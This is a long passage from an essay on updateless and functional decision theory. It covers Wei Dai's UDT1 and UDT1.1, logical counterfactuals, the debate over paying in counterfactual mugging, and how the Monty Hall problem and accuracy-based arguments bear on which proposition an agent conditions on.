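The urn of five red and five white balls from the previous section shows how an agent can learn from experience without changing any weights. The ten individual balls can come out in 10! orders, about 3.6 million. These orders produce only 252 colour patterns, and each pattern arises from 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders, so all the patterns are equally likely.

For any policy and any complete pattern, let q be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the successive colours. The total logarithmic score for that pattern is log₂ q. The values of q for the 252 patterns sum to at most one, so the average of log₂ q is highest when every q equals 1/252, by the same inequality the agent used to reject rival priors. The best possible average score is therefore −log₂ 252, or about −7.98 bits.

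To achieve it, the agent must always state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. Dai ran the program on one particular order, with these results:

| Draw | Colour | Stated probability of red | Probability given to the colour drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| 2 | Red | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 3 | White | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 4 | White | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| 5 | Red | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 6 | Red | 2/5 | 2/5 |
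| 7 | Red | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 to 10 | White | 0 | 1 each time |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 1/252. In any other order, the denominators still run from 10 down to 1. The numerators are rearranged, but they are still 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the red balls and the same for the white ones. The product is always (5! × 5!)/10!, so the agent's total score doesn't change.

The updateless agent keeps all the orders at their original weights, and its predictions change only because its input includes the balls already drawn. Dai suggested that it could find a good policy by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each and keeping the best.

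### The flaw in the first version

That search compares whole functions, but the procedure Dai wrote down chooses one output for one input. The two methods agree about the urn, since the best prediction after a red ball does not depend on what the agent would have predicted after a white one. In 2010 Dai found a problem in which the methods disagree, though he had assumed they would always agree.

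Omega tells the agent that it has just copied the agent and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Under the original procedure, now known as UDT1, the copy that gets the input 1 has to judge what the other copy would do if S returned A on input 1. Suppose it thinks that the other copy would also choose A. By symmetry, it must think that if it chose B, the other copy would choose B as well. It then expects to gain nothing from either choice.

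Suppose instead that it expects the other copy to do the opposite of whatever it does. Both choices then seem to earn $10, and if it breaks the tie alphabetically, it chooses A. The copy with input 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. They receive nothing, although each expected $10.

UDT1 can succeed here if its designer gives it a suitable mathematical intuition. Suppose the first copy is certain that the second will choose B, whatever the first does, and the second is certain that the first will choose A. The first copy then chooses A, the second chooses B, and both certainties are correct. The reverse pair of certainties would have worked equally well, and nothing in the problem favours either pair. The designer has worked out the right answer and built it into the agent. A designer could use the same method to make the agent choose badly in any problem.

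The difficulty remains even if the agent's expectations must be accurate. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent receives nothing if it would have chosen a different amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent is sure it would have chosen $10 after tails, its best choice after heads is $10, and the same holds with heads and tails swapped. Its beliefs about itself are then accurate, and changing only one of its two answers would leave it with nothing, but it receives $10 when it could have had $20.

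### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's repair, which he named UDT1.1, is to choose all the answers together. The agent sets its input aside and considers every possible policy f, meaning every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement. In McAllister's notation it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all combinations E,

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. It picks the policy f* with the highest total, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X).

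There are four policies in the problem of the two copies.

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 tie, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Both copies will choose the same policy, because neither has used its number yet and so both do the same calculation. If the rule is to take the first in the list, both pick policy 3, and then copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. In the coin example, always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent takes the $20.

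UDT1.1 also relies less on the mathematical intuition. A UDT1 agent must guess how its program would respond to other inputs, and those responses depend on the same procedure it is carrying out. Under UDT1.1, each policy the agent considers already specifies all the responses, so the agent can work out directly what two copies following that policy would receive.

UDT1.1 also works for an agent that, as in Nesov's story, first hears about the game when Omega asks for the money. The agent can plan for the first time at that moment and still reach the plan it would have chosen before the toss, because the calculation of f* does not use the result of the toss. The agent needs no earlier promise or commitment.

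UDT1.1 requires a much larger search. The doctor in the previous section could plan for each test result separately, but UDT1.1 allows any payoff to depend on the entire policy. In some possible worlds the agent receives a reward for one particular policy and nothing for any other, so it cannot find that policy by improving one answer at a time. Dai described a brute-force search for simplicity and expected a real agent to use a cleverer method.

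### The missing account of dependence

Neither version explains how the mathematical intuition works. Dai introduced it because no real agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and he called how to handle this uncertainty an open problem. He also called the use of expected utility to weigh uncertain mathematical claims a "temporary placeholder". McAllister's formal version requires only that M supply probabilities that sum to one, and leaves open how much M can infer about the code of the world-programs.

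The formulas therefore don't determine a choice until someone specifies M. For any output, there is an M under which that output leads to good histories and every other output leads to bad ones, much as a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. An agent that conditions can correct many mistaken beliefs about its acts by trying those acts and seeing what happens. This is harder for the beliefs that matter in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that has seen heads will never observe what Omega would have done after tails.

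It is also unclear what M is supposed to measure. S is a definite program, so its output on input X is a mathematical fact, even if nobody has calculated it yet. If S returns "pay", the claim that it returns "refuse" is false in the same way as 17 × 23 = 400. To compare the two acts, the agent needs to know what would follow from a mathematical falsehood.

An agent could choose by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if S returns Y on X, then the utility is u", but it would need a way to separate informative proofs from empty ones. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies everything, so an agent that proved it would not return Y could then prove that returning Y leads to a utility of minus one million, or plus one million.

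Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same gap. An agent following it compares what would happen if the mathematical function that represents its decision procedure had different outputs. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers someone who can see a million dollars in one of two boxes. The theory evaluates taking both boxes by supposing that it had recommended doing so, in which case the person would probably have ended up with only $1,000. The visible million does not affect this calculation. The essay points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such an impossible supposition.

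An agent can learn by calculating as well as by observing, and this creates a further problem. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, there is an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box that contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to take the closed box alone. Suppose the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's program, find out what the prediction was, and treat the result as a fixed mathematical fact. Taking both boxes now looks better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning about the agent, without simulating it in detail, so it leaves the closed box empty.

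UDT1.1 does not prevent this. The agent ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but its mathematical intuition still changes as it calculates, so in effect it conditions on the results of its own thinking. It might do better not to run the predictor's program, but the two formulas don't specify when to stop calculating.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) identifies two recent ideas as promising for research on how an ideal agent should decide. One is policy selection, which UDT1.1 provides. The other is an account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if a program returned something other than its actual output. Dai's mathematical intuition is a placeholder for such an account.

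Another open problem Dai named is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. A person may want fewer people to be ill, but a world-program is a long series of computational steps in which nothing is labelled "person" or "ill".

But the worlds on the list don't have to be computable. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them exist. A universe with a halting oracle could then have a positive weight, whereas a universal prior gives it no weight. The agent could take such a universe into account only as far as it could reason about it with its mathematical intuition.

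### Agents with different programs or aims

The repair in UDT1.1 works for copies because they have the same program and the same preferences. Without those assumptions, the theory gives much less guidance, as two games show. In each, two players choose C or D, and the table lists the first player's payoff followed by the second's.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
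| Both choose C | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First C, second D | 0, 5 | 4, 5 |
| First D, second C | 5, 0 | 5, 4 |
| Both choose D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing D whatever the other does, but both prefer the result when both choose C to the result when both choose D. If the players know that their reasoning is identical and will lead to the same choice, they only need to compare the 3 each gets if both choose C with the 1 each gets if both choose D, so they choose C. This knowledge doesn't help in the coordination game, where both players get nothing if they choose alike. They need to choose differently, but each wants to be the one that chooses D. Two copies with shared aims could use their numbers to settle which of them chooses D. Players with opposed interests would also have to agree on a rule for using the numbers, and each prefers the rule that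 favours it. After finding the flaw in UDT1, Dai suggested that considering how the players' choices match might never be enough, and that one might have to directly specify a fair way of merging their preferences.

Choosing policies can make an agent a stronger bargainer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. The proposer offers $1 if they know that the responder will accept anything, but $5 if they can predict that the responder will reject anything less. Arbital lists refusing bad bargains and resisting simple forms of blackmail among the things that updateless agents do.

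But the other side may be able to do the same. Suppose a person and a far more intelligent machine each write down a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. The person writes $9, knowing that the machine will predict this and that its best reply is to demand $1. The machine could instead insist on $5 whatever it predicts, but if the person has already settled on $9, both get nothing. Each player wants its own policy to influence the other's demand. Before an updateless agent can choose, it needs a view about which player's demand depends on the other's policy, and it has to get that view from its mathematical intuition.

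Agents that cooperate with their own kind can also do worse than an outsider. Suppose a large group of updateless agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. One of them has changed so that it always chooses D, and nobody can tell which one it is. The others still choose C, because almost every partner they meet reasons as they do, and they receive 3 in nearly every game. The changed agent receives 5 every time, so it has good reason not to become updateless again. None of the updateless agents could gain by a policy of choosing D, because the others would then do the same.

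## Whether refusing to pay is a mistake

An agent that always chooses D among updateless agents earns more than they do, but only because they mistake it for one of them, so its earnings are weak evidence that it reasons better. Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty. The dispute is over which of two undisputed comparisons should be used to judge the agent's choice. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more in expectation than a policy of refusing, but once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

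### The case for paying

Demski stated the ex ante standard in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. Demski wrote that when defenders of UDT say it gets the most utility, they mean that its policy has the highest expected value by the agent's own prior. MacAskill thought this would make people act on outdated beliefs. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. Under this standard, he argued, they should still order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer.

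Another argument for paying uses a contract. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov imagines an agent that hears about the game in advance and agrees to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refuses Omega. After heads, even an agent that conditions will then pay, because refusing would cost it more. It never forfeits the $1,000, so it ends up with the same amount as if it had paid without a contract. Defenders of paying ask why a rational agent should need the contract.

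An agent that follows functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), will pay, because it compares the possible outputs of its decision function without first conditioning on the coin. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed the theory, because its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children.

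A reader of Nesov's post compared the problem to a raffle. A company sells 100 tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left when the sellers reach your house, and you are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Another reader thought you owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend, and repaying him encourages him to do the same again, whereas Nesov specifies that Omega will never return. The story also doesn't say that Bob would give you a prize only if you were willing to cover a loss. The intuition that you should repay him may be more about debts to friends than about expected value.

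Paying also makes sense for an agent that still cares how things would have gone on tails, and such concern can be coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that preferences can depend on what would have happened under a different decision and still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions that lead to expected-utility maximisation, provided the descriptions of outcomes include the unrealised results. The proof concerns the results of other decisions, not of other coin tosses, but it makes it harder to dismiss concern for what did not happen as a confusion.

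An agent that has seen heads can care very little about the tails outcome and still pay. Suppose it values a dollar on tails w times as much as a dollar on heads. It pays if 10,000 × w is more than 100, which means w is above 0.01. If Omega's prize were only $101, w would have to exceed 0.99. An updateless agent facing a fair coin has a w of 1. But an agent with a w of zero is also coherent, so we cannot show that refusing is a mistake by appealing to coherence alone.

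The ex ante sum also depends on which predictors the agent might have met. Another reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying Omega has an expected gain of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has one of $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, which makes Omega more than about twice as likely as No-mega. An agent that conditions can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but an updateless agent has to keep both in the sum, so its case for paying still depends on p.

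### The case for refusing

MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that he thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy. If a person is certain what state the world is in and what each action will yield, they should take the action that yields the most. After heads, the agent knows that refusing leaves it with $100 and paying leaves it with nothing, so paying violates the principle.

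MacAskill illustrates the stakes with a case in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. If she had predicted the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She left a note explaining all this.

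Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. Under the prior, an agent that would take the left box even after seeing a bomb in it burns to death with probability 10^(−24), while an agent that would take the right box loses $100 almost every time. The first policy is better unless burning to death is more than 10^24 times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation more implausible than any that the rival theories make.

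Dai pointed out that the story has to specify what the predictor simulated. If she predicted the choice of someone who sees an empty left box, an updateless agent that sees a bomb will take the right box. The theories disagree only if she predicted what the person would do after seeing the bomb.

Demski accepted the recommendation and holds that a decision problem should come with a well-specified process that puts agents into it, and that a policy's score is its average over that whole process. Nearly everyone whose policy is to take the left box finds no bomb and saves $100. Scoring policies this way makes the standard precise, but someone looking at the bomb can accept the average and still see no reason to base their choice on it when they can already see what the result will be.

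Paying in counterfactual mugging is in one respect harder to defend than taking the left box in the bomb case, because an agent that pays Omega loses $100 half the time, however well Omega predicts. A reader of Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argued that the theory's followers lose only in situations that they will almost never be in. That is true of the bomb case, since a good predictor seldom shows a bomb to someone who would take the left box. Defenders of paying have to justify the more frequent loss by appealing to the prize on tails.

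Schwarz's own example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no danger of further demands. Under functional decision theory, this person should not pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He thinks that how a situation came about generally doesn't affect which choice is right. He prefers to judge a decision theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems arose. By this test, the agent that refuses Omega does better on heads. Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove from neutral premises that his test is right, and he thinks that his opponents can't prove theirs either.

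Both critics grant that it may be good to be the sort of agent that pays. MacAskill compares this to chess, where the standard for winning is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Which act is best and which disposition is best are separate questions, and the best disposition may sometimes produce a bad act. On this view, an agent should want to be a payer before the toss, but after heads its best act is to refuse. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) goes further and separates the two questions by definition, holding that decision theories concern which decisions are wise and sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader called this definition tendentious, which seems fair, since it excludes the updateless standard before the argument begins.

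Separating acts from dispositions also weakens the argument about the daughter. MacAskill notes that the theory one should want her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If functional decision theorists were burned at the stake, one would hope she followed a different theory. Schwarz adds that a designer can get the same benefits by changing what the agent cares about instead of its decision theory. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse blackmailers, and so will seldom be blackmailed. Similarly, suppose an agent conditions but would give up more than $100 to avoid the shame of refusing Omega. It pays on heads and collects on tails. The payers' success may therefore be a reason to want a certain character without showing that someone who cares only about money should pay.

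Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theorists always do better. Suppose someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, and has reason to believe that their father followed functional decision theory in the same situation. If the theory recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist unhappily than not at all. If they follow the theory, they should therefore have children, and they will have a much worse life than a causal decision theorist in the same position.

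Some of this disagreement comes from vague claims about which theory does better. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often make such claims without defining performance. Sjölander proposes imagining an intervention, such as an educational programme, that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and measuring the results. If the programme taught a large population to pay before Omega examined anyone, they would gain an average of $4,950 each. If it reached them only after Omega had made its predictions, they would lose an average of $50 each, and if it reached only people whose coins had already landed heads, they would lose $100 each. An explicit measure makes the claims testable, but choosing when to intervene raises the original dispute again.

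### Other branches and earlier commitments

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that most of the debate misses the real disagreement. Nearly everyone accepts that an agent should bind itself in advance if it can. They disagree about an agent that had no chance to do so, such as a machine blackmailed the moment it is switched on. Leaving aside the possibility that the agent is itself the predictor's simulation, the post finds three ways to make sense of refusing to pay. Other branches of reality might exist, and the agent's policy might help the versions of it there. The choice might somehow make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or the agent might be an abstract computation, which determines what happens in the physical world wherever something runs or predicts it. Each of these is a claim about what exists that most people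 would not accept without argument.

The first reading is difficult to apply to counterfactual mugging because Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic and that, even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. Almost nobody anywhere would then receive the $10,000. Dai replied to the 2026 post that he had stated his assumptions openly when he first proposed UDT. His agent can have preferences about other programs or mathematical structures whether or not they physically exist.

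One reader of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* denied that any of this is necessary. A person with ordinary views about what exists might judge an act good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. The reader was asked in what sense a strategy is successful for a newly created machine when it makes things worse for that machine, and answered that it has the best results in the machine's model of what would follow from each strategy. That standard is coherent, but it is the ex ante standard again, and someone who judges by what happens from now on has no new reason to adopt it.

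A more modest proposal, which the same post calls commitment theory, does not claim that paying is the rational choice. On this view, discussions of updatelessness are about being loyal to one's past self. A person can make a single, general resolution to do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to. When Omega later asks for $100, they pay because of that resolution, much as people get up early because they decided to the night before. They can agree with MacAskill that refusing would be the better choice for someone with no such resolution.

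This avoids the dispute over the word "rational", and it can cover games that the person never foresaw. But it works only if the resolution binds them. Someone who can reconsider after heads still faces the original question, and someone who can't is in the same position as the agent with the $1,000 contract. Commitment theory also doesn't apply to an agent that never made the resolution, which is the case in dispute.

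### When Omega asks on both sides of the coin

In counterfactual mugging, someone who refuses to pay can point out that they are $100 better off in the world they actually live in. This reply is unavailable in the symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_It devised independently. In this version, Omega asks for payment whichever way the coin lands, and rewards an agent that would also have paid if it had landed the other way. An agent that starts with $100 has four policies.

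| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on heads | 0 | 10,100 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,100 | 0 |
| Refuse on both sides | 100 | 100 |

An agent that always pays finishes $9,900 ahead of one that always refuses, whichever way the coin lands and however biased it is, so comparing them doesn't require weighing one branch against the other. The example therefore shows that an agent cannot always safely ignore what it would have done on different evidence, because here its balance on heads depends on its answer on tails.

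An agent can consistently pay in the symmetric problem and refuse in the original problem, counterfactual mugging. In the symmetric problem, an agent that sees heads may be confident that it would have given the same answer on tails, since the side of the coin makes no difference to its reasoning. It can then treat its decision to pay as a sign that Omega predicted payment, and expect to receive $10,000 in the world it is in. This reason for paying concerns only the actual branch, and it disappears in counterfactual mugging because no prize can arrive after heads.

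A causal decision theorist need not pay in either case. Omega has already made its prediction about the other side of the coin. After heads, the agent therefore ends up with $10,000 by paying or $10,100 by refusing if the prediction was favourable, and with $0 or $100 if it was not. Refusing is better by $100 whatever Omega predicted. The same reasoning leads to defection in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and people who accept it there will probably accept it here.

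If Omega asks for $200 on tails, the two answers are less likely to match. An agent that always pays still finishes with $10,000 after heads and $9,900 after tails, but it can no longer assume that its answer to one request settles its answer to the other. It therefore has more reason to compare whole policies. But as long as payers come out ahead on both sides of the coin, the example doesn't show what to do when they lose on one of them.

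In 2026 Leong published *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, which replaces the reward with a threat. Omega asks for $1, and does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicts would have refused if the coin had landed the other way. One reader said he would refuse because his other self does not exist, so nobody would suffer. Another replied that Omega would correctly predict this and the damage would fall on the reader himself. Another objection is that the new version looks like extortion, which some people refuse on principle even though they would accept a bribe. Leong answered that one should assume nobody will find out and that refusing cannot deter Omega. The sums are more dramatic than in the original version, but the threat adds this complication, and the gap between the symmetric problem and counterfactual mugging remains.

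### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Whether an agent that conditions would rewrite itself to pay depends, as with a binding promise, on when it considers the question and on whether it treats its choice as evidence of Omega's prediction. The table shows how much the agent would expect to gain if it treats its choice as evidence (an evidential reasoner) and if it does not (a causal reasoner).

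| When the agent considers it | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines the agent | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| After the prediction, before the coin is visible | −50 | 4,950 |
| After heads | −100 | −100 |

The figure of −50 comes from a one-half chance of having to pay $100 with no effect on the prize.

A causal reasoner that rewrites itself does not become fully updateless. Suppose one predictor examines it on Sunday, it rewrites itself on Monday, and a second predictor examines it on Tuesday. Each predictor then tosses a coin and plays Nesov's game with it. The rewritten agent will pay the second predictor but not the first, because on Monday it could no longer affect the first prediction. An agent following UDT would pay both. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* calls the rewritten agent "son-of-CDT", after causal decision theory, and notes that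 it still gives in to a blackmailer who acts before it can rewrite itself.

Some theorists accept this. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* defends an evidential agent that makes its commitments using everything it currently knows. Such an agent should succeed in problems it had some reason to anticipate, which is arguably all one can reasonably ask. According to the post, it differs little from an updateless agent except around the time of its creation. That exception might be serious, because an agent free to rewrite itself from the start could make permanent commitments while it knows almost nothing.

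Dai's second charge, against updating, therefore does not hold for an agent that thinks about Omega early enough. But such an agent has learned only that it would profit from being different. It would learn the same thing if somebody offered it 4,950 to believe that the Earth is flat, and the offer would not be evidence about the Earth's shape. So MacAskill and Schwarz could accept that the agent would rewrite itself and still maintain that refusing to pay is the rational act.

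The agent can also keep conditioning as its rule for updating beliefs. After heads, the rewritten agent can be certain that the coin landed heads and still hand over the money, because it has changed how its beliefs lead to action.

A narrower form of the criticism still applies to an agent that has already seen heads, and to a causal reasoner once Omega has made its prediction, because neither has a calculation available that favours paying. This is a blind spot only if refusing is a mistake, and the agent might be right to refuse.

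### Dai's doubts about the alternative

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he now doubted that it was "even on the right track". He listed seven open problems, most of them wide open, and suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest in UDT if its supporters had presented it as a source of new puzzles.

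One of the seven weakens the argument from self-modification, because a causal decision theorist among updateless agents, like the one that always chooses D, would want to stay as it is. In the discussion under his post, Dai said this removes a major argument for UDT, since agents that update don't always want to become updateless.

A reader replied that the example has more to do with group size than with decision theory. If two groups each coordinate perfectly among themselves and care only about their own members, the smaller can exploit the larger. Dai answered that a lone updateless agent among causal decision theorists gains no such advantage, so the situation is not symmetrical. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of learning agents, described agents that first demand their best possible result, then gradually lower their demands until some coalition can guarantee what its members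 want. If such agents lower their demands at different speeds, two of them may cooperate while a third defects. A causal decision theorist could then become an agent of this kind without losing its advantage. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics works out, but said it left open how an agent should choose its prior.

Another problem is that the utility function in UDT ranges over the histories of whole worlds, so it cannot express a preference that this particular person, here and now, should do well. Dai observed that people seem to have such preferences. Someone who cares about their own bank balance, and not about the balances of people like them in other possible worlds, has a reason to refuse to pay Omega, but UDT excludes that reason from the start. Dai did not know how to accommodate these preferences, because they can bring an agent into conflict with its own copies and lead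 it to want different values. In his comment on the 2026 post about metaphysics, he described progress in the field as "significantly stalled".

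## Which proposition the agent should condition on

In the discussion under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, one reader thought that UDT's supporters misuse the word "updating" by also applying it to things better described as "naive updating" or "updating the wrong thing". Someone else replied, "Pray tell, what is the right thing to update?" Two others disagreed about Bayesian updating itself. One wrote that it is always right and that the only question is how to approximate it efficiently, and the other wrote that it is the wrong thing to do in counterfactual mugging.

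If the first reader is right, the agent may not need UDT. Conditioning requires a proposition as well as a prior, and we have so far assumed that the proposition is "the coin landed heads". If the agent should condition on something else, its refusal to pay Omega might come from misapplying a sound update rule.

### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall problem is the standard example of updating on the wrong proposition. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty, knows where the car is and must open one of the other doors to show a goat. If the car is behind door 1, he chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random. He opens door 3 and lets the contestant switch to door 2.

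| Car behind | Monty opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

The contestant knows that Monty opened door 3, and should condition on that rather than only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3. Conditioning on Monty's choice removes the bottom row and also the top row, where Monty opened door 2. Door 1 keeps 1/6 and door 2 keeps 1/3, so switching wins with probability 2/3, which is the correct answer. Conditioning only on the car not being behind door 3 removes just the bottom row. This leaves doors 1 and 2 with 1/3 each, so switching wrongly seems to win half the time.

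Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, get the same figure by multiplying each door's initial probability by the chance that Monty would open door 3 if the car were there. They also describe a game in which Monty opens door 2 or door 3 at random, wherever the car is, and happens to reveal a goat. There the correct figure is one half. The contestant sees the same thing in both games but should draw different conclusions, because the games differ in what Monty would have done had the car been elsewhere.

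*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) attributes the error to conditioning in too small a set of possibilities. The "naive space" for the Monty Hall problem consists of the car's three possible locations. The "sophisticated space" also includes Monty's protocol, which specifies what he would do in every circumstance, and conditioning in this space gives the right answer.

Conditioning in the naive space works only if a report is equally likely in every possibility it leaves open, a requirement statisticians call coarsening at random. Let q be the chance that Monty opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. He is certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so the requirement implies q = 1. The same argument applied to Monty opening door 2 implies q = 0, so no host who always reveals a goat can meet the requirement for both doors.

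The sophisticated space can be hard to use. After Monty opens door 3, the chance of winning by switching is 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind the contestant's door. That chance can be anything from one half to one, so the contestant needs to know q. In more complicated problems, as *Updating Probabilities* points out, the agent would have to list everything an informant could have said, and may realize only afterwards that the list was needed. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for people who know that naive conditioning is wrong but do not know the protocol.

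An agent with a universal prior already works in a sophisticated space. Its programs must print everything it observes, including which door Monty opens, so it eliminates the programs in which he opened door 2.

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging also contains Omega's whole protocol. Even with the protocol included, conditioning on "Omega asked me for $100" leaves only the possibilities in which the coin landed heads. The agent therefore refuses to pay, although it has not made the contestant's mistake.

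### Accurate beliefs

Philosophers have studied the choice of proposition more generally by asking which update rule leads to the most accurate credences. They measure accuracy with a scoring rule, usually a strictly proper one, under which any agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. The logarithmic score from the urn example is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which penalises a credence of p by (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and by p² if it is false.

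Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected accuracy, under conditions they defend independently. Schoenfield (2017) showed in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the proof assumes that exactly one of the propositions the agent might learn is true, and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns is true. Together, these assumptions mean the agent is certain that it will learn one of these propositions if and only if that proposition is true.

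Schoenfield proved that when either assumption fails, the most accurate rule is to condition on the proposition that one has learned P, where P is the strongest thing one has learned. In one of Schoenfield's examples, a radio might report rain in Singapore or might produce only static. Suppose the chance of rain is one half. If it is raining, the radio has an even chance of reporting it. In every other case, the radio produces only static.

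A listener who hears static learns nothing directly about the weather, so conditioning on what they have learned leaves the probability of rain at one half. But they hear static in every dry case and only half the wet ones, so conditioning on having learned nothing lowers the probability to 0.25/0.75, or one third. Before the listener turns on the radio, the expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 under the first rule and about 0.167 under the second, which is Schoenfield's.

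Under Schoenfield's rule, anyone who learns P must become certain that they learned P. Some philosophers deny that people always have such access to their own evidence. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) calls people "externalists" if they think someone can have evidence that doesn't entail that they have it. Aaron Bronfman proposed comparing only the rules that a person can competently carry out, which might exclude Schoenfield's rule for someone who learns P without realising it. Schoenfield answers that this would produce a messy rule that varied from person to person and wouldn't look like ordinary conditioning either.

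In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) start from the idea that people often fail to do what they plan. They ask which rule it is best to plan to follow, given how the plan is likely to go wrong. In one of their cases, someone is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. The person waiting always recognizes the friend, but mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time.

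| Who comes in | Taken for | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 1/2 |
| Stranger | Friend | 1/4 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 1/4 |

The most accurate plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is the friend when the friend comes in, and to be certain that it is a stranger when a stranger comes in, even though the plan will misfire half the time in the second situation. Conditioning on a proposition about who has come in could not produce the 2/3, because it would move the initial credence of 1/2 to 1 or 0, or leave it unchanged. On one view, the evidence when the friend comes in is simply that this is the friend, so one should plan to become certain of it. But anyone who plans this will also become certain in the middle case, where a stranger comes in, and so will be wrong in a third of the cases in which they feel sure it is the friend.

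One could reply that the person should condition on "I take this to be my friend". Isaacs and Russell answer that the guess in their model may be only a device for calculating what the plan will lead to, and need not be a psychological fact that the person has any opinion about. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, does not find the device helpful, because ordinary conditioning involves no guess about which world is actual.

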